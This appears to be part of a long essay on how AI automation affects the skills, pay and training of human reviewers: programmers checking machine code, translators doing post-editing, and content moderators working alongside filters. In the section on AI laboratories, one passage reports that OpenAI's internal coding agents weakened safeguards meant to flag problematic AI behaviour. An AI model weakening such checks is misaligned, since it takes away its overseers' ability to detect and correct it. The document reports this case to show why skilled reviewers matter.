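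Beginners can learn more from studying good work than from struggling with problems. In experiments with algebra students, John Sweller and Graham Cooper (1985) found that those who studied some worked solutions learned faster than those who solved every problem themselves. Later research found that this advantage shrinks, and can reverse, as people become more competent. A beginner might therefore learn a lot from reading good machine-written code, but would need to write some to keep improving.

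Sweller and Cooper's students also knew that the solutions were correct. A beginner who reviews code has to decide whether it is correct, and may learn bad habits from code that only looks professional. Shen and Tamkin's results are consistent with this. The AI group had seen plenty of working code but fell furthest behind the others in finding errors. The assumption is too strong as a general rule, but it may well be true of finding errors, which people seem to learn partly by making and fixing their own.

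The claim that nothing can substitute for a junior job is the weakest part of the argument. Software has a huge supply of practice material, because every bug found and fixed in a project's history can become a reviewing exercise with a known answer. Trainees could also practise on simulated failures, as pilots do. Customer-support agents apparently learned from an AI assistant's suggestions while doing their ordinary work, and some of Shen and Tamkin's participants learned about as much with AI as others did without it.

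These substitutes all take time that could go to finishing work, and trainees have to resist letting the machine do the exercises. The trial runs for Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggest that many trainees will let the machine do them anyway.

**Will firms pay for training?** In the past, juniors covered much of the cost of their own training by doing useful work. In a made-up example, a junior programmer costs $90,000 a year, including the time of colleagues who help, and does routine work worth $80,000, so the firm pays $10,000 for a year of training. If an AI agent can do the same routine work for $5,000, the junior's work saves the firm only $5,000, and the cost of the training rises to $85,000.

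The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms in a competitive market won't pay for skills that are useful to other employers. A trained worker can leave for a rival or demand the full market wage, so the firm never recovers its money. Singh and colleagues explain that in Becker's analysis, trainees bear the cost by accepting lower pay while they learn. That worked tolerably well when the cost was $10,000, but few people could accept a pay cut of $85,000.

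Firms do pay for some general training. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed in 1999 that this can make sense if training raises a worker's output by more than it raises the wage other firms would offer. If output rises by $40,000 a year and the wage by $25,000, the firm gains $15,000 for each year the worker stays. It would recover a training cost of $10,000 in eight months, but a cost of $85,000 would take more than five and a half years, and many programmers change jobs sooner.

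Firms may also invest in skills to attract staff. In a model by Singh and colleagues, workers prefer jobs that teach them something, which can lead employers with fixed pay scales to compete by offering such jobs. But this competition favours workers who are already fairly skilled in the model, so it would do little for beginners.

Firms will probably train fewer reviewers than they collectively need, because each has a reason to hire experienced staff trained elsewhere, and they can't all do that for long. But a shortage would raise reviewers' pay, and people might then pay for their own training, as many doctors and lawyers already do. Reviewers would probably be expensive and reviews rushed for a while, possibly for years, because expertise takes so long to build.

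**Will anyone still need human reviewers?** A person who starts programming in 2026 might be a senior reviewer by about 2036. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. If AI soon checks its own code better than any person could, training new reviewers would be a waste. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) describes a model of a similar problem, in which schools put too much time into skills that AI is making less valuable. But a firm would lose some money by training reviewers it didn't need, and it couldn't train them quickly if it turned out to need them.

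### Inside the AI laboratories

AI companies' own staff use the newest models before most other people and check work whose mistakes could affect later models. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). Engineers said that Claude let them do a wider range of work, such as building user interfaces, which they would once have left to specialists. Anthropic also reports that some worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code. One said that when producing output is so easy, it becomes harder to take the time to learn anything.

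Much like Shen and Tamkin's participants, an engineer who takes on unfamiliar work with Claude's help has to judge code in a field they never learned to work in alone. The staff reported worries, but Anthropic did not test whether they had become worse at finding errors.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work, according to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Its researchers were still doing more than approving finished work. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully, over half had needed at least one human intervention along the way.

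OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents succeeded without any intervention. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the agents may not have improved by that much.

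With success rates like these, a researcher who delegates long tasks still gets plenty of practice at solving problems, which by Bainbridge's reasoning should help maintain skill. Failures this common are also harder to overlook than rare ones. But the amount of practice depends on the task. Agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, and only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Someone who mostly oversees monitoring may therefore lose skill much sooner than someone who mostly oversees coding.

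Researchers at OpenAI also ask one another for help less often. Several teams held regular sessions to help colleagues with failed experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical help. OpenAI presents this as the removal of a bottleneck, and for an experienced researcher it probably is. But a beginner may get a working fix from an agent without hearing how an expert would have found the fault. Anthropic's engineers also expressed concern about working together less.

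The errors these reviewers need to catch can be serious. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. To recognise such a change in a pull request, a reviewer has to know what the safeguard was for and how the code implemented it.

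## What happened to translators who became post-editors?

Translators were correcting machine drafts, a job they call post-editing, long before programmers began reviewing large amounts of machine-written code a few years ago. There is a fair amount of evidence on how post-editing has affected translators' pay and employment, but much less on how it has affected their skill.

### From the 1950s to language models

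In 1954 an IBM computer translated a few dozen Russian sentences into English at a public demonstration. The American government wanted to read Soviet science, so it funded machine translation generously for the next decade. People corrected the machine drafts because they were too poor to use otherwise.

In 1966 a US government advisory committee, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), reported that post-editing machine translations saved nothing. When a Georgetown University project tried to produce useful machine translations in 1962, post-editing them took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In another trial described in the report, eight translators found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier and six found it about the same. Research funding fell after the report, according to an essay on machine translation by the Oxford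 economist Carl Benedikt Frey.

Post-editing survived in a few organisations with large volumes of similar documents. The European Commission began using machine translation in 1976, and the Pan American Health Organization followed in 1980. By 2014, about 39 percent of respondents to an industry survey used it somewhere in their work (Lesznyák, 2026, *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I*).

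Neural machine translation, which Google introduced in late 2016, made drafts much more fluent. By June 2017, the translation company RWS had announced it was replacing more than 100 in-house translators with post-editors, according to APsA's *Are translators necessary*, an essay critical of the large agencies. Language models brought another wave of automation after 2022. Girletti and Lefer's *Lost in compensation* (2025) reports that over half of the projects at language companies involved machine translation, according to the 2025 European Language Industry Survey.

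Post-editing grew more slowly. In the same series of surveys, it rose from 12 percent of the services companies provided in 2022 to 16 percent in 2023, while ordinary human translation made up about 32 percent. Human translation's share had fallen by ten percentage points between 2021 and 2022, but Lesznyák notes that this share went to services such as technical writing and multimedia, not to post-editing.

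### Checking a translation

An agency typically sends a post-editor a file with the original sentences in one column and the machine's draft in the other. The post-editor checks whether each draft sentence means the same as the original. Even if it does, the post-editor may change a term or an awkward phrase. A bad sentence may need translating again from scratch, while sentences that need no changes are accepted. The post-editor can spot some faults, such as two different translations of the same technical term, only by reading sentences together.

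In the 2026 Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, describes post-editing as two or three times harder than translating. To check a draft thoroughly, he has to study it and the source text at once.

The errors have also become less obvious. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025), a blog post, quotes the translator Victoria Livingstone on how Google Translate once turned the name of an asthma programme run by HIP, a health insurer, into the Spanish for "asthma of the hip". Any Spanish speaker would have noticed. When Livingstone tried the phrase again in 2025, ChatGPT got it right. But it gave a literal translation of an advertisement that compared water pollution to rubber duckies, which are iconic in the United States. Years earlier, a colleague from Mexico City had found the literal version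 bizarre, and the two had written "toys" instead. ChatGPT's version was grammatical, so a post-editor would have had to think about how a Mexican viewer would react to it.

An experiment by Masaru Yamada (2019) suggests that fluent drafts make errors harder to catch. Student translators corrected a smaller share of the errors in neural drafts than students in an earlier experiment did in drafts from older software. The neural drafts were better to begin with, so the finished translations still contained fewer errors.

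### How the draft steers the translator

A post-editor sees the machine's translation before thinking of their own. In 2013 Spence Green, Jeffrey Heer and Christopher Manning had professionals translate from English into Arabic, French and German, sometimes from scratch and sometimes from a machine draft. With a draft, they worked faster and produced better translations on average. They also stayed closer to the machine's wording and spent a larger share of their time without typing or moving the mouse.

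Antonio Toral (2019) compared post-edited texts with translations made from scratch of the same originals in several language pairs. The post-edited texts had a less varied vocabulary and followed the structure of the source language more closely. Readers may not notice these differences, though, since Joke Daems and colleagues (2017) found that neither people nor a trained computer program could reliably tell post-edited texts from human translations.

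The difference probably matters most in literature and advertising. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral (2022) compared human, post-edited and raw machine translations of a Kurt Vonnegut short story into Catalan and Dutch. Reviewers rated the human translations most creative, the post-edited ones second and the raw machine output last. Professional translators did both the translating and the post-editing, so the machine draft seems to have kept them from solutions they might otherwise have found. For a washing-machine manual, the customer may want a translation that stays close to the original.

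These studies measure the text and not the translator. But a draft that regularly supplies the wording also takes away practice in finding it.

### Pay per word and pay per hour

Agencies pay less per word for post-editing because they expect it to go faster, so a lower word rate doesn't necessarily mean lower hourly earnings. Girletti and Lefer surveyed 176 freelancers in Belgium between June and August 2024, and 194 in Switzerland between October 2024 and January 2025, and asked about both word and hourly rates. The table shows the average rates agencies paid the Belgian freelancers, with the number of respondents in brackets. The last column is the hourly rate divided by the word rate, and is not in the paper.

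| Service | Rate per word | Rate per hour | Words an hour at which the two rates pay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | €0.10 (90) | €35.40 (5) | about 350 |
| Post-editing | €0.06 (40) | €33.04 (7) | about 550 |
| Revising a human translation | €0.03 (31) | €37.94 (38) | about 1,260 |

Agencies that paid by the hour paid roughly the same for translation, post-editing and revision, although very few respondents translated or post-edited at an hourly rate. Revision had the lowest rate per word and the highest per hour. Most Belgian post-editors charged by the word, and they had to process about 67 percent more words per hour to earn as much as they would have by translating.

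Whether post-editing saves time depends on the draft. Silvia Terribile analysed one language company's records of 90 million words translated or post-edited by 879 linguists. Post-editing was usually faster than translating, but not always, and speeds varied so much that averages could mislead. The amount of text a post-editor changed was also a poor guide to how long the work took, since someone can spend ten minutes checking a legal term and then leave it unchanged.

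Post-editors paid a flat rate per word earn less per hour when the draft is bad, because corrections take time but bring in no extra money. The quickest way to earn more per hour is to accept more of what the machine wrote. Hourly pay removes that incentive, and 59 of the 81 Belgian respondents who answered the question thought it the best way to charge for post-editing. Agencies nevertheless paid per word of the original text in 63 of 79 cases, according to Girletti and Lefer's longer Belgian report, *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025). In about four-fifths of cases, they also applied a discount for sentences that resembled earlier translations. The figures in the table don't account for these discounts.

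Some cuts were much deeper. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency used to offer $5 per minute of video and cut this to $1.50 when it switched to post-editing. If he could translate six minutes of video in an hour, for $30, he would have to post-edit 20 minutes in an hour to earn the same.

Translators who run the software themselves can keep the time it saves. In Belgium, 39 percent of survey respondents admitted that they had at least occasionally used machine translation without telling the client and charged the full rate. Because translators hide some of this work, surveys probably understate how much post-editing they do.

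Bargaining power seems to matter a good deal. Of the Swiss respondents who gave details of their post-editing, 60 percent did it for direct clients, compared with 16 percent in Belgium. These Swiss clients paid an average of 94 francs an hour for post-editing, slightly more than the 90 francs that direct clients paid for revising human work. Swiss agencies paid an average of about 50 francs, according to the six respondents who gave an hourly rate for them. Living costs are higher in Switzerland and its respondents were more experienced, but neither explains why direct clients paid so much more than agencies in the same country.

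The price of ordinary translation had changed less. Belgian agencies paid about 10 cents a word in both 2018 and 2024, though inflation had reduced the real value of that rate. Much of the loss for translators who work for agencies may therefore have come from work shifting to post-editing, which pays less. Among the Belgian respondents, 21 percent were satisfied with their income from post-editing for agencies, compared with 33 percent for translation.

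### Other surveys of working conditions

The Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), a British professional body, surveyed 381 of its members in August and September 2024. Only a quarter felt that their pay was fair for their experience (*Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability*, ITI, 2026). *Translator Work-Related Quality of Life report published* (Sakamoto, 2026) reports that members who did more post-editing tended to rate their pay as less fair, and reported less control over their work and lower general wellbeing. They also enjoyed post-editing more than members who did little of it.

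Post-editing may not have caused all of this. Translators who are short of work may take post-editing jobs they would otherwise refuse, and a shortage of work is itself bad for wellbeing. Self-selection could also explain the enjoyment, since people who hate post-editing avoid it if they can afford to.

For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026), Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in November and December 2025 and received 175 complete responses. Respondents generally said their work was shifting from translation to post-editing. Twenty-nine percent said AI had made them think of leaving the profession, and 18 percent were undecided. Almost half of the sample had been translating for more than 20 years, so some of those considering leaving may be close to retirement anyway.

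The 2025 European survey covered 654 freelancers in 42 countries. Fewer than half thought translation was a viable long-term career, and 23 percent were considering leaving. Among those with less than two years' experience, the share who saw a long-term career in it fell from 69 to 41 percent in a year. But 57 percent said they earned enough from freelancing. Girletti and Lefer point out that the number of freelancers taking part had fallen by 29 percent since 2024, so the least successful may already have left. They also cite a more positive survey from 2024, in which about 70 percent of 600 respondents said their rates had risen or stayed the same.

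### Were 28,000 jobs lost?

Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes studied how machine translation affected translation jobs in the United States. In his essay, Frey writes that about 28,000 fewer jobs for translators and interpreters "emerged" between 2010 and 2023 than he would have expected without widespread use of the technology. News reports often describe this as 28,000 lost jobs, but the number refers to growth that didn't happen. If a hypothetical occupation could have grown from 50,000 to 90,000 jobs but reached only 62,000, it would be 28,000 jobs short even if nobody had been dismissed.

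*Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compares areas of the United States where people took up Google Translate at different rates after its mobile app launched in 2010. Translator employment did worse where more people used it. The full study by Llanos-Paredes and Frey covers 695 local labour markets. It includes placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, and a method for separating the effect of Google Translate from local conditions that might affect both its use and translators' jobs.

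This is good evidence that machine translation held back employment, but the size of the total effect is less certain. A client in Ohio can hire a translator in Oregon or Argentina, so some of the effect of Google Translate use in one place will appear elsewhere. The study also counts interpreters with translators and doesn't separate post-editors from either.

More recent American data do show a fall. According to the Financial Times, the number of translators and interpreters almost stopped growing around 2010 and has dropped markedly in the past five years. Their share of all employment is almost 20 percent below its peak, and their typical pay has fallen below the average for the whole economy. These figures leave out freelancers. The number of new translation projects on large online marketplaces, which is the best indication of how freelancers have fared, fell by almost half in the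 two years after ChatGPT appeared.

Evidence from other countries is older. Borgonovi, Hervé and Seitz (2023), in *Not lost in translation*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), used online job advertisements from ten countries to track demand for language professionals between 2015 and 2019. That period covers the arrival of neural translation but not of language models. Advertisements are also a weak measure of demand for language professionals, because agencies can send work to freelancers without advertising.

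None of these sources counts post-editing jobs, so they can't show how many translators became post-editors and how many left. Employment statistics don't show a loss when a translator keeps the same number of clients but now corrects drafts for 60 percent of the old rate.

### What is known about skill

None of the research described here tests how well professionals translate unaided after months or years of post-editing, which is a serious gap given how long the job has existed. The Financial Times' headline about deskilling refers mainly to the job, which has become more routine and attracts less experienced people. The headline would be accurate even if individual translators had kept all of their skill.

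Studies of students come a little closer. Quinci (2024) gave a legal translation task to 110 final-year and 54 first-year master's students to see whether a ready-made draft affected their research and the quality of their work. Robert, Schrijver and Ureel, in *Comparing L2 translation, translation revision, and post-editing competences in translation trainees*, looked at three abilities that employers sometimes treat as interchangeable. These comparisons can show how students perform with and without a draft, but not what a long period of post-editing does to someone who could already translate well. Lesznyák followed trainees' translation and post-editing over time, but the trainees were on a course meant to improve their translation, so their progress can't show whether post-editing alone would maintain their skill.

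A simple experiment could directly test whether post-editing preserves or erodes translators' expertise. Researchers would randomly assign experienced translators to six months of either post-editing or translating, then ask both groups to translate a new text and to find planted errors in a machine draft.

Until recently, most post-editors probably still had plenty of practice at translating. In Belgium, post-editing averaged 27 percent of the workload among the 67 people who answered a survey question about it. The British average was 23.5 percent, although nearly a fifth of respondents said post-editing was more than half of their work. Skill loss would be most likely in that group, and an average across all translators could easily hide it.

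An agency can also end up with less skilled post-editors without anyone losing skill. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing, and that people with less experience take the work instead. The British survey fits this account, since members willing to post-edit tended to have less than ten years' experience. Bowker and Rodrigues report that 57 percent of respondents to a 2022 survey in France refused such work because it was dull or badly paid. If the best translators leave, the agency's checking gets weaker while errors are becoming harder to see.

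Training is also under strain. Trainees used to learn on general, straightforward texts, which machines increasingly translate. Of the 48 Quebec respondents who could supervise a student placement, 23 had become less willing to do so because of AI or were no longer willing at all, while seven had become more willing. The sample is tiny, but the degrees that lead to certification in Quebec require a placement, so even a modest shortage of supervisors could keep people out of the profession.

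### Has post-editing been a passing stage?

Some machine-translated texts never went through post-editing. Microsoft began publishing raw machine translations of technical-support articles in the early 2000s because most of those articles would otherwise have gone untranslated. A customer trying to fix a printer can put up with clumsy sentences, and hiring an editor would have cost more than the errors did.

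Other work has moved from post-editing to full automation. More companies are beginning to drop the human editor because they are satisfied with the raw output, according to the Financial Times, which bases this on its reporting among translators and gives no count. Full automation is available even for fiction, long the standard example of what machines couldn't translate. In 2025 the British company GlobeScribe offered AI translations of novels for $100 a book. No human translator could compete with that price, but the offer doesn't show that many publishers want the service.

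Some clients at the other end of the market still pay for full human translation. Lesznyák cites interviews with experts in high-end translation, who used machine drafts far less than the researchers had expected. In a Hungarian agency's survey of 150 translators in 2021, about a fifth of clients reportedly forbade machine translation. Bowker and Rodrigues report that the European survey of 2026 found business growing in entertainment, arts and culture.

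Public bodies differ on how much they still need human translators. A Finnish journal article, *Mihin kääntäjiä ja tulkkeja enää tarvitaan tekoälyn aikakaudella?*, collected 14 responses on whether society still needs translators and interpreters, including from the language services of the police and the European Commission's translation department. The respondents considered them indispensable, partly because a mistranslation can endanger a life or a citizen's rights. Most respondents work in translation or represent people who do, so their answer is unsurprising, but the risk is real. But Canada's federal Translation Bureau plans to cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030.

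Post-editing has lasted for decades as an occupation, even though a particular kind of text may need it for only a few years. As machines improve, contracts or marketing copy that people once translated from scratch move into post-editing, while simpler texts move out of it and go to readers unchecked. Whether the number of post-editors grows or shrinks depends on which flow is larger. Post-editing rose from 12 to 16 percent of services between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that more work was coming in than leaving. Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* describes a forecast in an industry report that post-editing will remain a core part of the work, and that post-editors will also write prompts and use software that estimates which drafts are likely to be bad.

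That software could also turn post-editors into exception handlers, who see only the sentences it flags. Those sentences would be the hardest, and correcting them would probably take a better translator than agencies attract at their current rates.

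## What happened to content moderators as automated filters improved?

Content moderators decide whether posts and videos break a platform's rules. At the largest social media companies, many became exception handlers years before software began picking out doubtful sentences for post-editors. The companies publish how many posts they remove and how many they later restore, so outsiders can follow what happens when an employer cuts back human review. However, the figures are easy to misread.

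### From user reports to flagged posts

Early moderators at Facebook and YouTube mostly reviewed posts that users had reported. They judged each post against the rules without first seeing an automated decision.

As filters improved, a larger share of cases came from software instead of user reports. Of the hate speech that Facebook acted on in late 2017, its software found about 24 percent before any user reported it. Three years later, the share was 97 percent. A typical filter gives each post a score for how likely it is to break a rule. The platform automatically removes posts with very high scores and leaves up those with low scores. Posts in between go to a moderator, who confirms or reverses the filter's judgment. Moderators also label examples for engineers and review appeals from users whose posts were removed.

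Engineers can train the next filter on these decisions because each one pairs a post with a verdict. Suppose a filter can't distinguish joking insults between friends from real ones. Once moderators have judged 50,000 such posts, engineers can retrain the filter on their verdicts, and it may then handle most similar posts alone. Appeals are especially useful because they include many cases that someone initially got wrong. Facebook's owner, Meta, trained the language models replacing some of its reviewers partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

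Some contractors provided Meta with both content moderation and AI training. Covalen, one such firm in Ireland, is a fairly direct case of workers helping to train their replacements. In 2026 it announced that about 700 jobs in Dublin were at risk, on top of 300 redundancies announced in late 2025, because Meta wanted to rely less on outside suppliers (Eurofound keeps a record of such restructurings).

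But this training data lacks human judgments on posts that a filter removes by itself, unless the author appeals. Engineers therefore learn little about the filter's most confident mistakes unless the company also checks some posts at random. Similarly, the doctor in de Véricourt and Gürkan's model can't learn whether the machine was right when no biopsy is done.

### The spring of 2020

In March 2020, the pandemic forced YouTube and Facebook to find out how well their filters worked with far fewer people. Both companies sent reviewers home, and many could not do the work there, partly because of the privacy of users' data. YouTube announced that it would rely more on automated removal and that some videos would come down by mistake. Its transparency reports show what followed:

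| YouTube | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

YouTube's removals and appeals both nearly doubled, so the share of removals that people appealed stayed just under 3 percent. But the share of appeals that succeeded rose from a quarter to about half. The increase in mistakes may have been larger than the rise in successful appeals, because YouTube mostly did not penalise uploaders when no person had reviewed the removal. That gave them less reason to appeal.

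YouTube said it had chosen to remove too much rather than too little, especially in sensitive areas such as child safety and violent extremism. It had changed the criterion, in the sense used earlier for reviewers, and the filters had not necessarily become worse at telling good videos from bad. Human reviewers had previously cleared many of the harmless videos that a strict filter catches, but for a few months there were too few reviewers to do so.

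Between the first and second quarters, the number of posts Facebook acted on for hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, which the company attributed largely to better detection technology. Over the same period, the number for suicide and self-harm fell from 1.7 million to about 900,000 on Facebook and from 1.3 million to 275,000 on Instagram. Facebook explained that it relied heavily on people to review this material. Their decisions, it said, also helped its software find near-identical copies, so without reviewers the software had fewer examples to match.

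Facebook often couldn't offer appeals, so its appeals data can't show how often its filters were wrong. It also stopped estimating how much nudity and graphic violence users saw, because those estimates require people to judge a sample of posts.

Human reviewers came back within months. In September, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was returning more of the decisions to people, and removals fell to about 7.9 million in the third quarter. In November, more than 200 Facebook moderators signed an open letter protesting having to work in offices during the pandemic. They wrote that the company had tried to rely on AI, which "wasn't up to the job". The moderators had an interest in saying so, but YouTube's decision to bring people back supports their claim.

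This experiment tested the filters of 2020, introduced in a hurry during a crisis. Language models can follow a written rule and take more account of context, so the result might be different in 2026.

### TikTok's 97 percent

TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos worldwide between April and June 2026, and automated systems detected 97.4 percent of the violations, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), which summarises the company's enforcement report. The figure appears in a caption in Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026) as 97 percent of all moderation, which is a different quantity.

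TikTok's percentage doesn't show how much work moderators do, because it leaves out every video they reviewed and left up. Suppose filters remove 97 videos and send another 20 to moderators, who remove three and clear 17. Automation then accounts for 97 percent of removals, but people made 20 of the 117 decisions, or 17 percent.

Earlier reports show how quickly the share changed. The table uses figures from The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*, Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, Khusoko and allAfrica. Except for the 97.4 percent, the percentages and the column of other removals are calculated from the published totals.

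| Quarter | Videos removed | Credited to automation | Other removals | Reinstated, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 189 million | 87% | 25 million | 3.9% |
| October to December 2025 | 175.3 million | 87% | 22.7 million | 4.8% |
| January to March 2026 | 184.0 million | 96.7% | 6.0 million | 4.8% |
| April to June 2026 | 188.3 million | 97.4% | 4.9 million | 3.3% |

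At the start of 2026, TikTok removals not credited to automation fell by almost 75% in one quarter, while total removals barely changed. Filters may have taken over a large amount of work at once. TikTok may also have changed how it classifies videos that software finds and a person then removes.

The share of removed videos that TikTok reinstated did not rise afterwards, whereas YouTube's share doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 percent in 2020. This is mildly encouraging about the newer filters. TikTok (2026) presents the low share of reinstated videos as a measure of accuracy, but it is closer to a minimum for the error rate, because many people whose videos are wrongly removed never appeal.

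The clearest figures on staff come from Europe. In the first half of 2024, TikTok had 6,354 people moderating content in the European Union (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). In the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, which was 41 percent fewer than two years earlier but 64 more than in the previous six months. Social Media Today, which reports the later figures, also says that TikTok made 94.1 percent of its removals in the EU without human review.

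Automation may not explain all of the cuts. In 2022, some moderators in Colombia who worked for the contractor Teleperformance earned as little as £235 a month, compared with about £2,000 for moderators in the UK (TBIJ (2024)). A company can save a lot by moving moderation jobs to a lower-wage country, even if its filters don't improve. In Dublin, TikTok put 667 jobs at risk in July 2026 and planned 321 new ones, for a net loss of about 300, according to The Irish Times (2026). Net Influencer summarizes the company's description of the change as a move from frontline tasks to "higher-skilled, judgment-based" positions. If that's accurate, the remaining moderators resemble Autor and Thompson's accounting clerks, who became fewer but more expert.

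### Meta's 90 percent

Headlines about Meta match the underlying figure even less closely. In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. By the end of the year, they were expected to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content, according to heise's summary. The headline *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents this share of some tasks as a share of all reviewers.

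If the affected types of content made up 40 percent of all reviews and software took over 90 percent of those, the total number of human reviews would fall by only 36 percent. The number of reviewers might fall by less, because the remaining cases would probably be harder and take longer. This 90 percent is easy to confuse with a separate figure from May 2025, when NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments for new features (WYSU, 2025). Those assessments are not decisions about posts.

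In its own March announcement, Meta (2026) gave no percentage. It promised to introduce the new systems over several years, once they consistently perform better than existing methods, and to reduce its use of outside vendors. People would still make the most consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

By July there were complaints about those appeals. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to more AI. It doesn't show how common the mistakes were, but it suggests that human review may have been hard to reach even where Meta had promised it.

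### Does Meta's AI make fewer mistakes?

Meta says that in its tests, the new systems made 13 percent fewer enforcement mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. If both figures come from the same posts, the systems were better than people at telling violations from acceptable posts, rather than just flagging more posts.

Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the change had been "a mess". According to their accounts, summarised in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and one employee who tried to contact colleagues about a problem found that their teams no longer existed. The AI often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly removed posts. Users found it harder to get such mistakes corrected.

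Both accounts could be true. In a made-up example, human moderators misjudge 10 percent of posts in every language. The AI misjudges 8 percent of posts in the major languages, which make up 90 percent of all posts, and 15 percent in the other languages. Its overall error rate is 8.7 percent, which is 13 percent lower than the human rate, but speakers of the smaller languages now face 50 percent more mistakes.

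Meta disputes that coverage is getting worse. It says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. For someone whose language had no reviewers, a mediocre filter may be an improvement. But judging a language's jokes and insults well is much harder than processing the language.

It is also unclear which model the test results describe. Meta gave the same two percentages in June and November, and in November it attributed them to its latest tests. Between those dates, it told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Because the comparison is with reviewers as Meta employed them, it doesn't show how well people would do with more time or better knowledge of a region.

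A fairly simple study could settle most of this. It would take a random sample of Meta posts in each language, including unflagged ones. At least two fluent speakers familiar with the local context would judge each post without knowing what the AI or the reviewers had decided. Meta would then publish hit rates and false-alarm rates for the AI and the reviewers, by language and type of violation, and repeat the study whenever it changed models. An outside body should choose the sample, because Meta stands to save billions of dollars, according to the Financial Times.

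### The case for replacing moderators

The best argument for automating this work is its effect on the people who do it. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated content for TikTok in London, told Elton that the job meant watching terrorism, rape, child sexual exploitation and self-harm. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. By 2024, a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. Those moderators were suing the company, so their diagnoses don't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general, but the harm is plausible and serious.

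If software can recognise a known video of child abuse, there is no good reason to make another person watch it. Keeping moderators in the job to preserve their skill harms them as well as costing money, which is true of few other approver jobs. Meta names repetitive reviews of graphic content as work for its AI systems.

TikTok users published more than 42.2 billion videos in the second quarter of 2026. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would require roughly 780,000 full-time reviewers. People can look at only a small fraction of the videos, so software will make most of the decisions, whatever the company thinks of human judgment.

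These arguments support filters more strongly than they support the way companies are cutting staff. If software removes the easy spam, the remaining moderators may see fewer disturbing videos in total, but those videos may make up a larger share of what they review. Better pay, counselling and shorter shifts could also reduce the harm. TikTok moderators told The Independent that their workplace was stressful, that managers strictly tracked their targets, and that they had hoped a union would help. Covalen workers went on strike over their redundancy payments in May 2026, so they evidently did not see losing their jobs purely as a relief.

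### The expertise that left

No published study seems to have tested whether moderators become worse at judging posts after years of confirming a filter's flags. The loss of experienced people is more visible. In an open letter quoted in Israel (2026), *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, the union at TikTok in Dublin lists those at risk, including experts in particular languages and markets, specialists in child abuse and violent extremism, and the people who write the rules. Unions have reason to stress how valuable their members are, but TikTok seems to have held a similar view of some of the work. It wrote in internal documents from May 2025 that certain categories needed human judgment, according to Foxglove's *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*. Foxglove, a campaign group, supports the moderators suing the company.

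Local knowledge matters because the meaning of a post can depend on last week's news. A nickname for a politician may be harmless until a crowd chants it during an attack on a minority. A moderator who follows the country's politics might notice the change at once, while a filter trained on older decisions would still classify the nickname as harmless.

Language models weaken this argument somewhat. Older filters needed thousands of labelled examples to detect a new form of abuse, whereas a language model can apply a new rule as soon as someone writes it down. Meta also says its systems can adapt to new slang and code words, and that in early tests they caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had found. Software may well spot new scams sooner than people do, because scams follow patterns across many accounts, but a person probably still has to notice when a rule on political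 speech in a small language needs changing.

TikTok's plan to keep specialists also leaves open where future specialists will come from. People used to learn what abuse looks like by reviewing ordinary posts, and the filters are taking over that work.

### Can anyone audit the filters?

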